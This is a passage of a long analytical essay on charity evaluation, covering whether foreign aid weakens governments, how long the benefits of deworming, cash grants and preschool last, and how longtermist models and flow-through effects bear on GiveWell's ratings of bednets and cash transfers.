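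Clough (2015), in *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, worries more about charities that work alongside public services. If parents stop complaining about the government clinic because a charity treats their children well, the clinic may get worse for the poorest people, who depend on it most. A charity may also hire away the government's nurses and managers by paying them more. Randomised trials easily miss such effects, because the clinic gets worse for the comparison group too.

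Arguments that foreign aid weakens governments or their accountability combine three claims: aid lowers taxation, it damages political institutions, and charities displace public services. Any one of these could be true without the others.

### Do governments tax less when they receive aid?

Some governments have depended on aid heavily enough to make the first claim plausible. *The curse of aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) reports that aid paid for two thirds of Burkina Faso's government budget in the late 1980s. In Rwanda, Mali and Niger, it paid for more than a third during some five-year periods between 1960 and 1999.

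*Does foreign aid harm political institutions?* (Jones and Tarp, 2015) summarises a popular argument by Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle that governments that depend less on their own revenue are less accountable to citizens and have weaker incentives to build effective institutions. Some cross-country studies have found that aid lowers tax collection, but Oliver Morrissey and his co-authors found no robust link. Poor countries collect little tax and also attract a lot of aid, so low tax collection and high aid would be correlated even if aid had no effect on taxation.

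Lower taxes would also have to make governments less accountable. The blog post *Aid and institutions* questions whether accountability rises in proportion to taxes, since Denmark and Sweden would then be more accountable than Britain and France. It also notes that many active political movements draw on students and others who pay relatively little tax.

### Does aid make countries less democratic?

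Two studies of more than 100 countries each reached opposite conclusions.

| | Djankov and colleagues | Jones and Tarp |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1960–1999 | 1983–2010 |
| What they measured | Democracy, on a scale from 0 to 10 | The average of five measures, including democracy, political terror and the independence of judges |
| Main result | Five years of high aid lower the score by 0.6 to 1 point | Extra aid worth 1% of GDP raises the average by about 2% of a standard deviation in the next four years |

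"High aid" in the first study means more aid, relative to GDP, than three quarters of the sample received. For comparison, Niger's democracy score fell from 8 to 0 after a military coup in 1996. Djankov and colleagues also calculated that, over forty years, aid averaging 1.9% of GDP would take a country from the average starting score to no democracy. Oil revenue would have to average 12.2% of GDP to have the same effect.

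Donors may send more aid to countries whose institutions are already getting worse, which would make aid look harmful. To address this, Djankov and colleagues used a country's earlier income, its population and its strategic interest to donors (such as membership of the Franc Zone) as instruments for aid, much as Acemoglu and Johnson used predicted mortality. Jones and Tarp consider the assumption that earlier income affects institutions only through aid a strong one. The same assumption seems at least as strong for region, since Central America's politics differ from West Africa's for many reasons besides aid.

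Jones and Tarp instead followed countries over time and tried several statistical methods. With six of them, they estimated that aid improved institutions by between 1.3% and 2.2% of a standard deviation. But they found no clear effect when they simply compared changes in aid and institutions between the first and last six years. They conclude that the data give no grounds for saying aid systematically harms institutions, but they don't claim to have proved that it improves them.

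The end of the Cold War may explain part of the disagreement. *The effects of aid on political outcomes*, a literature review for the charity analysts SoGive, cites a 2016 study by Sarah Bermeo, which found that aid made democracy less likely during the Cold War, but that afterward the link disappeared except among the closest military allies of the United States. Donors who want an ally's loyalty have little reason to object when its ruler steals the money or cancels an election.

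The purpose of the aid matters too. Most of the gain in Jones and Tarp's study came from steady funding for areas such as courts, civil society and public administration, which made up only about a tenth of all aid. The study grouped health aid with other social spending, humanitarian relief and debt relief in a broad remaining category. The estimated effect of that category was positive in all nine versions of the main test but statistically significant at the 5% level in only two.

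Deaton's mechanism has some support. The SoGive review describes several studies in which droughts and other economic shocks made autocracies more likely to move towards democracy. By the same logic, aid that relieves hardship could help an autocrat stay in power. But in studies of longer-lasting changes in income, higher income mostly has a neutral or positive effect on democracy.

Specialists therefore rely a good deal on judgement. Blattman (2013), in *Is aid a roadblock to development?*, finds it hard to believe that African countries would be as democratic without aid, but admits that he hasn't seen much evidence for this view. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) conclude that studies of aid and institutions are poorly matched to the theories they test.

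### Can politicians take the credit for a charity's work?

Aid could keep a bad government in power if voters thank politicians for help that foreigners paid for. The economists Guiteras and Mobarak tested this in Bangladesh, where an NGO was helping villagers improve their sanitation. When the NGO chose households by public lottery, the winners didn't change their opinion of local politicians, but politicians successfully claimed credit when people couldn't see how the NGO had chosen.

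*The effects of aid on political outcomes* reports that a trial of GiveDirectly's cash transfers in Kenya found no large village-wide effects on voting, turnout or attendance at political meetings. Recipients became less willing to sell their votes. But politicians had more dealings with neighbours who got nothing, perhaps because those neighbours were now relatively poorer and cheaper to win over. The villages also formed more community groups, which raised more money from local politicians.

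Other programmes have made poor people less dependent on politicians. In rural Brazil, households that received a water tank were 17% less likely to ask a politician for a private favour. A study of the Brazilian government's cash transfers found that when coverage in a municipality rose by one percentage point, the mayor's side lost 0.8 points of the vote. The share of the local budget going to health and education rose by 0.4 points, the opposite of what Clough fears.

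Nobody knows whether bednets affect politics. Officials can probably take credit for nets more easily than for GiveDirectly's cash, because national malaria programmes help run the distribution campaigns. Publicising who paid for the nets might make it harder for officials to take credit, without reducing people's trust in their government. In experiments in Bangladesh and Uganda, telling people that foreigners had funded a local project didn't lower that trust, perhaps because they see attracting aid as part of the government's job.

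### How a health charity differs from a government donor

Most of the cross-country evidence concerns official aid, much of which passes through the recipient's treasury, and officials can divert it on the way. Djankov and colleagues cite a survey which found that Ugandan primary schools received, on average, only 13% of the grants intended for them between 1991 and 1995. A charity that delivers bednets itself leaves less for officials to steal, and they can't use nets to pay soldiers.

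The Congo grant is also too small to free the government from the need to tax. It comes to about $92 million a year over three years, which is roughly 0.13% of the country's annual output of about $70 billion, compared with 8% for Burkina Faso's aid in the late 1980s.

Deaton doesn't think these differences remove the problem. If a charity gives money to poor people, an extractive government can take some of it from them. If the charity gives them health care, the government can spend its own health budget on something else. In an interview that *Julia Galef and Angus Deaton podcast discussion of RCT* reproduces in part, he recommends changes in rich countries instead, such as letting African countries sell more of their goods there and relaxing patents on medicines. But Singer noted that in *The Great Escape* Deaton had called the case for aid against diseases such as HIV and smallpox strong,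 which makes it harder for Deaton to object to nets.

### Do charities weaken public services?

A grant can be tiny compared with a country's economy but large compared with a ministry's malaria programme, as GiveWell's is in Congo. Clough's worry therefore seems more relevant to nets than Deaton's argument about taxes.

Evidence from Uganda suggests that NGOs can displace government services. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian studied villages where an NGO began to recruit its own health workers. In villages that already had a government health worker, the NGO sometimes hired that person away, which could leave the village with less care than before. In villages without one, the NGO added a service that people had lacked.

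GiveWell has asked whether its campaigns weaken routine delivery, in which clinics hand out nets and supplements year-round. It has made little progress on this question for nets. In Congo, campaigns and routine delivery partly support each other, because leftover campaign nets go to clinics, which later replace them for use in another campaign. Clinics there still need more nets than they get.

Vitamin A campaigns provide a little more evidence. GiveWell reviewed a past grant in Nigeria and found the programme much less cost-effective than expected, partly because routine coverage had risen in the meantime. The campaigns evidently hadn't stopped the routine system from growing, though it might have grown faster without them. In September 2025 GiveWell recommended a grant to help Ivory Coast and two Nigerian states move from campaigns to routine delivery. If that works, governments will take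 over a service that a charity started, which is what critics of aid say they want.

### The aid cuts of 2025

The United States abruptly cut its foreign aid in 2025. According to GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025), the US had been providing about $12 billion of health aid a year, a fifth of the world total, and GiveWell expected about half of it to be cut. If this aid had been discouraging recipient governments from paying for health care, they should have begun to spend more of their own money after the cuts.

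Some governments did find money. Nigeria's parliament, for example, added roughly $200 million to the country's 2025 health budget. But a budget shows only planned spending, and it takes years to learn how much a ministry really spent. In Malawi, health workers and officials told GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, that they had cut back preventive visits to remote communities and were scrambling to keep HIV testing and treatment going, and one official told him that people would die.

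Nobody could say how many. The US had also paid for many of the systems that count patients and tests, so the cuts made their own effects harder to measure. Its HIV programme normally publishes figures for the first half of the year by August, but in December 2025 it still hadn't published them. Many HIV grants had also paid to train health workers, improve laboratories and manage supplies. Deaton could take this as a sign that donors had been doing the government's job. A defender of aid could reply that donors had been building the state's capacity, and that cutting the grants destroyed it.

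The test is also imperfect. The US restored some malaria funding during the year, and several funding gaps that GiveWell had prepared for never appeared. A finance minister who expects foreign money to return has good reason to wait before replacing it. GiveWell and others also filled part of the gap. GiveWell (2025) says it spent about $40 million in direct response to the cuts, including small planning grants that kept malaria campaigns in six countries on schedule.

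We also can't learn much about Deaton's argument from a few months, because it is about how governments develop over decades. A ministry can't replace a supply chain in one budget year, however strongly its citizens demand it. A better test would compare actual spending and child mortality, over perhaps five years, between countries that lost a lot of aid and countries that lost little. If Deaton is right, the countries that lost the most should gradually tax and spend more than the others, and eventually provide better care.

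### What would this do to the rating of nets?

Defenders of aid often answer Deaton by pointing to its successes. Brookings' *Angus Deaton, his Nobel Prize, and foreign aid*, for example, credits aid with much of the halving of malaria deaths since 2000. Aid may still do political harm, but the harm would have to be very large to outweigh that benefit. In *Aid Scepticism And Effective Altruism*, a reply to Larry Temkin, the philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues that listing possible harms settles little unless we also judge how large and how likely each one is, because even buying goods from a poor country might help a company bribe an official.

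GiveWell's adjustments for nets in Uganda include nothing for political effects. The SoGive review comes closer to a number, though only for cash. It starts from a study in which countries that became democracies ended up with 15% to 25% higher output, and treats that as probably an upper bound. It then values a permanent change to democracy at 3.99 years of doubled income for every household. A GiveDirectly transfer gives one household the equivalent of 2.9 such years. In a country of N households, a transfer would do more harm than good only if it lowered the chance of democracy by more than

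2.9 / (3.99 × N) = 0.73 / N

(The review gives about 0.5/N, which doesn't match its own inputs.) A programme that reached a tenth of all households would have to lower the chance by about 7 percentage points. The review calls effects this large inconceivable, given how little politics changed in the Kenyan villages.

The same method leaves less room for error with nets, because a campaign spreads a modest average benefit over a very large population. At 16x the benchmark, the Congo grant produces about 13 million units of value, each worth one year of doubled consumption for one person. Congo has roughly 110 million people, so the grant would do no net good if it lowered the chance of democracy by

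13 million / (3.99 × 110 million) ≈ 3%

or 3 percentage points.

Even the results of Djankov and colleagues imply a smaller effect. They found that aid worth 1.9% of GDP for forty years would remove all the democracy of an average country. The grant is worth 0.13% of GDP for three years, so in proportion it would remove

(0.13 × 3) / (1.9 × 40) ≈ 0.5%

Treating this as a fall of half a percentage point in the chance of democracy would lower the rating from 16x to about 13x. The table also includes a deliberately pessimistic guess about displacement, in which the government cuts its own health spending by 50 cents for every dollar of the grant, and that money would have done a fifth as much good per dollar as nets.

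| Assumption | Rating of the Congo nets |
|---|---|
| No political effect, or the tiny gain that Jones and Tarp's results imply | 16x |
| The government cuts its own health spending | 14x |
| Political damage at the rate Djankov and colleagues found | 13x |
| Both kinds of harm | 12x |
| The chance of democracy falls by 1.9 points | 6x |
| The chance of democracy falls by 3 points | 0x |

A range of 12x to 16x is defensible on this evidence, and even 12x is well above GiveWell's bar of 6x. The calculation counts only democracy's effect on incomes, so a donor who also values political freedom for its own sake should make a larger deduction.

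If every dollar of aid does the same political damage, the deduction of almost 3x applies to any programme in a country as poor as Congo, and it removes a larger share of a weaker programme's value. It would remove most of the value of a cash programme rated at 3.3x. The Kenyan trial is a reason to doubt that cash does so much harm, but a trial that compares villages can't detect a change in national politics.

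Donors who share Deaton's view could pay for political reform instead. Singer told Deaton in reply that effective altruists would support such work if they expected it to do more good than nets. On the figures above, a campaign with the same $276 million budget would match the Congo grant if it raised the country's chance of becoming a lasting democracy by 3 percentage points. A donor could check how many nets arrived, but would have no comparable way to learn whether the campaign had changed those odds.

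## Do the effects of an intervention last, fade or grow?

The political harm that Deaton fears would be serious mainly because it could last for decades. Duration matters just as much for benefits. GiveWell assumes that a child who avoids malaria earns a little more for forty years, but researchers rarely follow anyone for that long. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found that few studies of development programmes last more than seven years, so evaluators usually have to guess what happens after that.

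### How duration changes the total

Suppose a programme produces a benefit b in its first year. Let d be the decay rate, the share of the effect that disappears each year, and let r be the rate at which the evaluator discounts later benefits. Over an unlimited period, the total is about

b / (d + r)

The table shows totals as multiples of the first year's benefit. It uses a 4% discount rate, which GiveWell has applied in its models.

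| What happens to the effect each year | Total over 40 years | Total with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 4% | 40 | Unlimited |
| Grows by 2% | 28 | 50 |
| Stays the same | 20 | 25 |
| Shrinks by 10% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Shrinks by 30% | 2.9 | 2.9 |

If the first-year benefit of one programme is counted as 1 and its effect never fades, it produces a total of 25. A programme that does three times as much good in its first year, but loses 30% of its effect each year, produces about 9. An evaluator who measured both first-year benefits perfectly could still rank the two programmes wrongly.

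The time limit hardly matters for effects that fade by 10% a year or more, because almost nothing is left after forty years. It matters a lot for effects that last. If an effect grows as fast as the discount rate, the total is proportional to the number of years the evaluator counts.

### Deworming after twenty years

Intestinal worms infect about one in five people worldwide, and treating a child costs less than $1 a year. The case for treating whole schools rests largely on one trial in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya. In 1998 a charity divided 75 primary schools into three groups. It began treating the first group that year, the second in 1999 and the third in 2001, so children in the first two groups got about 2.4 more years of treatment than children in the third. Researchers have followed about 7,500 of the pupils into adulthood, and after twenty years they interviewed 84%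 of those still alive.

Hamory and colleagues found that 15 to 20 years after treatment, the treated group's consumption was 14% higher. Its earnings were 6.5% higher over the period from 10 to 20 years after treatment. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The gains were concentrated among children who were over 12 when the trial began, and the estimates for younger children were slightly negative.

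Whether the effect faded depends on how it is measured. The table shows the gain in annual earnings, adjusted for local prices, at each survey. The comparison group's earnings come from *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* (Cohen, 2023).

| Years after treatment | Gain in earnings | Earnings in the comparison group | Gain as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $87 | $330 | 26% |
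| 15 | $83 | $1,165 | 7% |
| 20 | $85 | $2,133 | 4% |

The gain stayed the same in dollars but shrank as a percentage, because the comparison group's earnings rose more than sixfold. GiveWell values percentage gains, on the grounds that an extra dollar helps a poorer person more. By that measure, the benefit seems to have faded quickly.

In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* pointed out that GiveWell's model ignored this pattern. GiveWell had averaged the surveys and assumed that the gain began eight years after treatment and stayed constant for forty years. The institute estimated that the surveys implied a decay rate of 12% a year, which would reduce the total benefit by 60%. (The formula above gives a reduction of about 69%.) A 60% reduction would have put nearly all the deworming charities GiveWell recommended below its bar, which was then 10x.

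Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, replied that GiveWell had given too little weight to possible decay, but that the institute had exaggerated the importance of decay. The institute started its declining curve at the average of the three surveys. If the effect was falling, it must have started above that average. Cohen suggested that the right starting value might be twice as high, which would shrink the institute's 60% reduction to about 20%. The institute later accepted that a higher starting value was reasonable.

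The two sides also disagreed about GiveWell's existing discount, which left 13% of the measured gain. Cohen argued that if decay made the measured gain smaller, the gain would be more believable and need less of a discount. In his example, halving a surprisingly large result lowers the final estimate by less than 30%. The institute objected that an evaluator who corrects one input shouldn't adjust another just to keep the answer plausible. Cohen's argument is sound if GiveWell recalculates the discount by a fixed rule, but that rule depends on a starting belief that GiveWell chose by judgement.

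GiveWell's 2023 correction was small, lowering the estimated lifetime benefit of deworming by 10%. Cohen combined each survey separately with GiveWell's sceptical starting belief, and estimated that deworming raises income by 1.6% after ten years, 1.5% after fifteen and 1.3% after twenty. This decline of about 2% a year lowers the lifetime benefit by 19%. He gave this version and the old assumption of a constant effect equal weight, which roughly halved the reduction.

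Cohen had some reason not to trust the decline. Many participants were still in school at the ten-year survey, and the researchers didn't count farm profits until the fifteen-year survey, so part of the rise in the comparison group's earnings came from a change in measurement. Between the last two surveys, that group's earnings almost doubled while its consumption, if anything, fell. Cohen also looked at ten other studies that tracked the effects of childhood conditions on adult income. The effects shrank in three, grew in two and followed a mixed pattern in five.

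At GiveWell's current bar of 6x, a 10% reduction changes the decision only for programmes rated between 6x and about 6.7x. A decay adjustment would matter a little for other health programmes too. *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (McGuire, Plant and Dupret, 2022) estimates that applying its decay adjustment to the income gains from malaria control would lower the value of nets by 3% to 10%.

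Whether deworming raised incomes at all matters more than how quickly any gain fades, because the rate of decay is irrelevant if the true effect is zero. *A can of worms*, a later analysis by the Happier Lives Institute, found no statistically significant long-run effect of deworming on happiness in the same Kenyan data.

### Do cash grants give people a permanent lead?

In 2008 the Ugandan government gave thousands of young people about $400 each to start skilled trades. Four years later, the recipients were working 17% more hours and earning 38% more than a randomly chosen comparison group. From those results, an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that the grants had permanently lifted the recipients out of poverty.

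*The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* (Blattman, Fiala and Martinez, 2020) reports that after nine years, grant recipients no longer earned more than the comparison group. The recipients hadn't become poorer, but they had stopped expanding their investments, while people in the comparison group gradually earned more from their own businesses and casual work. The grant had let recipients reach a higher income several years sooner than they otherwise would have.

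That is still a benefit, but much smaller than a permanent gain. At a 4% discount rate, a lead that stayed constant for four years and then shrank steadily to nothing by the ninth would be worth about 5.7 times the first year's gain. A lead that lasted forty years would be worth 20 times the first year's gain.

In 2020, twelve years after the grants and during the pandemic lockdowns, Fiala, Rose and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same people again for *Timing matters*. Recipients were once again working and earning more, though only the men, and their households were no more secure in their food supply. Perhaps the skills and tools they had bought were most useful in a crisis. The effect had disappeared at nine years and returned at twelve, so a single decay rate can't describe it.

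Gains from other programmes have lasted longer. *The very long run impacts of cash grants during a crisis* (Fiala, 2023) contrasts the nine-year Ugandan result with two studies that found sustained increases in poor people's incomes after ten and eleven years. Those programmes, in India and Bangladesh, gave very poor households livestock, training and support. One possible explanation is that these families could never have saved enough to buy a cow and earn a living from it, whereas many young Ugandans eventually found another way to start a business.

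GiveWell assumes that the gains from GiveDirectly's transfers decline rapidly. In Rwanda, it expects consumption to rise by 76% in the first year, and the gains over the next nine years to total 134% of the first year's gain. If the decline is smooth, that implies a decay rate of about 43% a year. If the rate were 10%, the later years would be worth 550% of the first, and the programme's rating would rise from 3.3x to about 6.4x, just above GiveWell's bar, even with no change in spillovers.

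Early results from the Kenyan trial, collected five to seven years after the transfers, suggest that GiveWell may be too pessimistic. If GiveWell took them at face value, its ratings would rise to between 4x and 6x. It gives them little weight because outside researchers haven't checked them and other long-run studies of cash found less persistence. *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2023) also reports initial signs that areas that received more cash still had more businesses, or larger ones. GiveDirectly says a ten-year follow-up is coming and hopes it will show a lasting effect.

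Long follow-ups can also make a lasting gain seem to fade if researchers lose touch with the most successful recipients. Someone who uses a grant or an education to get ahead is likely to move to a city, where an interviewer may never find them. The Kenyan deworming team avoided much of this problem by tracking people across the country and abroad.

### Effects that disappear and come back

Programmes for young children often raise test scores for a year or two, after which other children catch up. But some of the children who took part do better as adults. An evaluator who used only the test scores to estimate how quickly the effects fade would miss this and conclude that the programmes achieve very little.

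The best-known case is the Perry Preschool trial, which began in Michigan in 1962 with 123 poor Black children. Those who attended the preschool scored higher on IQ tests at first, but most of this advantage disappeared within a few years of starting school. *Lifetime Effects* (Schweinhart et al., 2005) found that at age 40 their median earnings were $20,800 a year, compared with $15,300 for those who hadn't attended. A much larger trial in Tennessee produced a similar pattern. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Chetty et al., 2011) found that children randomly assigned to better classes lost most of their lead in test scores by their early teens, yet earned more as adults. The classes may have taught them habits such as effort and self-control, which tests measure poorly.

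Evaluators can't assume that every faded effect will return. In a later Tennessee trial of state preschool, Durkin and colleagues (2022) found that by the sixth grade, children who had won a place by lottery were doing worse in tests and behaviour than those who hadn't. Nobody yet knows how they will fare as adults.

Deworming has a similar gap between early and late results. Reviewers of its short-run effects have argued for years about a very small gain in weight. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports average gains of 0.11 kg and 0.13 kg from two recent reviews, with only the second statistically distinguishable from zero. So little extra weight seems unlikely to explain a 14% rise in consumption twenty years later. But children in the Kenyan trial were much more heavily infected than most, and the programme also affected their schooling. *The Case for Mass Treatment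 of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* reports that after ten years, women who had been treated for longer were 25% more likely to have attended secondary school.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Donors often can't wait twenty years for results, so economists try to predict late outcomes from several early ones. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard method. Researchers start with a dataset that records both early outcomes, such as schooling and first jobs, and later earnings. They use it to build a formula that predicts later earnings from the early outcomes, then apply the formula to everyone in a new trial. The difference in average predicted earnings between the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-run effect.

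The researchers tried this on a job-training programme in California. They closely predicted its average effect on employment over nine years using employment in the first year and a half. The prediction was also more precise than an estimate from the full nine years of data, because it left out much of the random variation in people's later lives.

The method works only if the programme affects the late outcome entirely through the early outcomes that researchers measured, and if the link between early and late outcomes is the same in both datasets. The Kenyan deworming trial shows how these assumptions can fail. Treatment added about 0.3 years of schooling on average. If each extra year raises earnings by 10%, the forecast based on schooling alone would be a 3% gain, about half the measured increase in earnings and about a fifth of the increase in consumption.

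The forecast would also have been wrong about which sex gained more income. Women gained more than men in schooling and test scores, but their consumption rose by only $89 a year, compared with $513 for men. Hamory and colleagues suggest that Kenyan women had fewer chances to turn education into income, since they did most of the childcare and housework. Schooling would, however, have correctly predicted which age group gained more income. Children over 12 gained 0.45 years of schooling and most of the extra income, while younger children gained almost no schooling.

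David Rhys Bernard tested the method on programmes whose long-run results were already known. *Estimating Long-Term Treatment Effects without Long-Term Outcome Data* (2020) used a Colombian programme that paid families to keep children in school. The method predicted effects well over five years but poorly over ten, because researchers had fewer useful early measurements for the longer forecast. His later work also suggests that such forecasts may have limited accuracy. If an evaluator used one to choose between a decay rate of 2% and one of 12%, the forecast error could easily be larger than the difference between the effects those two rates predict.

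GiveWell has sometimes paid for longer follow-up. GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley* (2022) recommended $1.4 million for a survey of the Kenyan cash trial after seven to eight years, mainly for the value of the information. If the results moved GiveDirectly above GiveWell's funding bar, they could redirect far more money than the survey cost.

### Do events from centuries ago still matter?

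Some economists think effects can last for centuries. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish rulers forced communities in part of the Andes to send men to work in silver and mercury mines. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) found that households in the affected districts still consume about 25% less than households just across the old boundary. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) found that people whose ancestors suffered most from slave raids trust their neighbours and relatives less today.

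If such results are right, some effects fade extremely slowly. Suppose forced labour had halved consumption in the Peruvian districts by 1812. For the gap to be 25% two centuries later, it must have shrunk by less than 0.4% a year. At 1% a year, only about a seventh of the original gap would remain.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Morgan Kelly, 2019) argues that many results of this kind may be illusions. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, religion, wealth and much else, so a researcher who compares 100 districts may have far fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence. Maps of two unrelated things can therefore match closely by chance.

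A simple example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the 100 districts belong to five regions of 20, and every district in a region had the same historical experience. Suppose also that the unexplained part of today's income has a correlation of 0.5 between districts in the same region. A standard analysis that ignores this correlation makes the result look too precise by a factor of

√(1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2

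An estimate that appears to be four standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance, is really about 1.2 standard errors away.

Kelly checked 27 studies from leading journals by replacing their historical variable with random noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of them, the noise commonly explained modern outcomes better than the real history did. He also replaced the modern outcome with noise, and found that the historical variable often seemed to explain that too. We therefore can't tell from many such studies whether the past had an effect or the pattern is a coincidence of geography. Comparing places on either side of a boundary, as Dell did, reduces the problem because close neighbours share most of their geography.

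Even the reliable studies are a poor guide to how long a charity's effects last. Researchers look for lasting effects of events that seem likely to have had them, and they seldom publish papers about forgotten events. Two centuries of forced labour is also a much larger shock than a campaign to distribute bed nets.

### When does the far future stop mattering?

A donor who gives future people the same weight as present ones would set the discount rate to zero, so the total would depend only on the decay rate. The table shows how much of the total value of a constant yearly effect comes after 100 years and after 1,000 years.

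| Decay rate per year | Share of value after 100 years | Share of value after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A donor can ignore effects after the first century at any decay rate found in the cash trials. But if the rate is 0.01%, almost all the value comes from people who will live more than a thousand years from now.

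In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers how this affects attempts to influence the very distant future. In his model, a donation slightly raises the probability that the world will be in a good state, such as one where human civilisation survives. The difference lasts until an outside event cancels it. For example, a later disaster might destroy the civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation might eventually replace one that had died out.

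Let p be the increase in probability, v the value of the good state per year, and x the yearly chance of a cancelling event. If v stays constant, the expected value of the donation is

p × v / x

This is the same formula as before, with no discounting and x as the decay rate. Suppose v is 8 billion healthy years of life per year, one for each person alive. At the Congo grant's cost of $4,100 per death averted, $1 million spent on nets saves about 244 people, or 14,600 healthy years if each lives another sixty. The next table shows how rare cancelling events must be for $1 million spent on the distant future to do more good than the nets.

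| Increase in the probability of survival from $1 million | Cancelling events must be rarer than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | One every 180 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | One every 18,000 years |
| 1 in 1 trillion | One every 1.8 million years |

Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space. The volume it can reach grows with the cube of time, so the donation's expected value is roughly proportional to 1/x⁴ instead of 1/x. Halving the chance of a cancelling event then makes the donation sixteen times as valuable instead of twice. Assuming this growth and a very small p, he finds that a donation aimed at the distant future does more good than one to present-day health if x is below a threshold slightly above 1 in 10,000 per year. Without the growth, the threshold is thousands of times lower.

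Nobody can measure x, the yearly chance that an event cancels the effect, and uncertainty about it raises the expected value of effects in the distant future. Suppose x is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. An effect would last 100 years on average if x is 1% and 10,000 years if x is 0.01%, so its expected duration is 5,050 years. Using the average rate of about 0.5% would give only 198 years. Almost all the expected value comes from the possibility that cancelling events are rare.

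Tarsney therefore thinks a donor who simply maximises expected value has a strong case for focusing on the distant future. But he warns that the case may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and some donors will reasonably refuse to base their decisions on those. In his model, he also assumes that the donation pushes the world towards a state that can sustain itself. Most of what a charity changes, such as a family's income or a village's trade, cannot sustain itself unless the benefits compound.

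## Does helping people now improve the long-run future?

A charity's benefits could compound if the people it helps go on to help others. Karnofsky defended this idea in a May 2013 GiveWell post on flow-through effects. He thought economic development and "general human empowerment" tend to bring further improvements that nobody planned. If so, saving a child from malaria may do most of its good through what she and the people around her later achieve.

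### The empowerment argument

Since the Industrial Revolution, life seems to have improved on nearly every measure Karnofsky could think of, including income and infant mortality. Rich countries also do better than poor ones on nutrition, education, civil rights and reported happiness. New technology has caused some harm, but societies have often dealt with it. For example, sulphur dioxide pollution, which causes acid rain, rose sharply in the United States in the mid-20th century and later fell a long way.

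Karnofsky reasoned that people who become richer, healthier and better informed can take on problems they previously had no time or money for. His example was GiveWell, whose founders could start it because earlier generations had given them wealth, security and education, invented the tools they used, and solved problems that might otherwise have taken up their attention. He credited governments and activists as well as markets for this progress, and admitted that nobody fully understands how it happened.

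He concluded that indirect benefits might be much larger than direct ones, and that the most important problem isn't always the best one for donors to fund. For example, even a donor who cares only about women's education could conceivably do more for it by buying bednets.

The history of whole societies is weak evidence about what one donation does. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in the comments that the correlation between wealth and good lives doesn't show that one causes the other. He believed that each does cause the other, but he based this on his general experience of life rather than on the correlation. Economists disagree about whether the health gains of the 1940s made poor countries richer, so at least one link in Karnofsky's causal chain is uncertain.

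### Can a smaller problem be the better one to work on?

Karnofsky illustrates his second conclusion with two problems, X and Y. We have a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives by solving X and a 0.1% chance of saving a million by solving Y. Each person saved has a 1% chance of taking on the other problem, with the same odds of solving it as we have. Karnofsky overstated how much the indirect benefits favour X, but they add 1,000 expected lives, bringing X's total to 1,100.

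Working on Y has a much smaller indirect benefit. If we solve Y, about 10,000 survivors will work on X and almost certainly solve it, saving another 1,000 people. We have only a 0.1% chance of solving Y, so this adds one expected life and brings Y's total to 1,001. The two problems are about equally good to work on.

That still supports Karnofsky's general point, since Y has lost a tenfold lead. But the example relies on the very generous assumption that each life saved by solving X leads, on average, to ten more. If that number were below about nine, Y would come out ahead again.

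Beckstead, who expected indirect effects to be proportional to direct ones, replied that the million people saved by solving Y in the example have only one small problem left to work on, whereas the real world has plenty. The last row of the table assumes that survivors can always find another problem as large and as hard as Y. It counts only the people they save, not anyone those people save in turn.

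| Expected lives saved | Working on X | Working on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only | 100 | 1,000 |
| Survivors can work only on the other problem | 1,100 | 1,001 |
| Survivors can always find another problem like Y | 1,100 | 11,000 |

With enough problems to go round, each life saved leads to ten more whichever problem we choose, and Y is ten times better again.

Karnofsky's remaining reply was that the people we help may be better placed than we are to solve some problems. If X's survivors were twice as likely as we are to solve Y, working on X would save about 2,100 lives and be twice as good as working on Y. He thought this was more common when people choose how to use their talents than when they choose where to give, because a person's chances of success vary widely between problems.

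Indirect effects would have to differ greatly between health and cash programs to change a donor's choice between them. If the uncounted long-run benefits of the Congo nets were as large as their counted benefits, their rating would rise from 16x to 32x. Cash in Rwanda, at 3.3x, would match that only if its uncounted long-run benefits were 8.7 times its counted ones. Karnofsky gave no reason to expect such a gap. He guessed that better health leads to economic development about as often as higher income leads to better health.

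Beckstead accepted a weaker version of the argument. He thought that, per dollar, ways of helping people vary less in how much they empower people than in how much immediate good they do, partly because the people who contribute most to society are often the hardest to help. Suppose a dollar does 10 units of immediate good for a poor farmer and 1 for a trainee engineer, but leads to 10 units of later good through the farmer and 5 through the engineer. Helping the farmer does ten times as much immediate good, but only about three times as much good in total (20 units versus 6).

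### How much good does extra wealth do?

Ord also doubted that the indirect benefits of wealth are large. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, as is commonly assumed, incomes that double every generation would improve lives by only a constant amount each generation. World output was about $70 trillion a year in 2013, so even a large sum of new wealth does little for the average person if nobody directs it to the poor.

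In 2012 average world income was about $12,000 a year after adjusting for local prices, roughly 28 times the income of GiveDirectly's recipients in Kenya. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, a dollar does about 28 times as much immediate good when it goes to one of those recipients as when it raises everyone's income by the same percentage. To match the direct effect of the cash, a donor who wanted to help people today by promoting global growth would therefore have to add about $28 to world output for every dollar donated.

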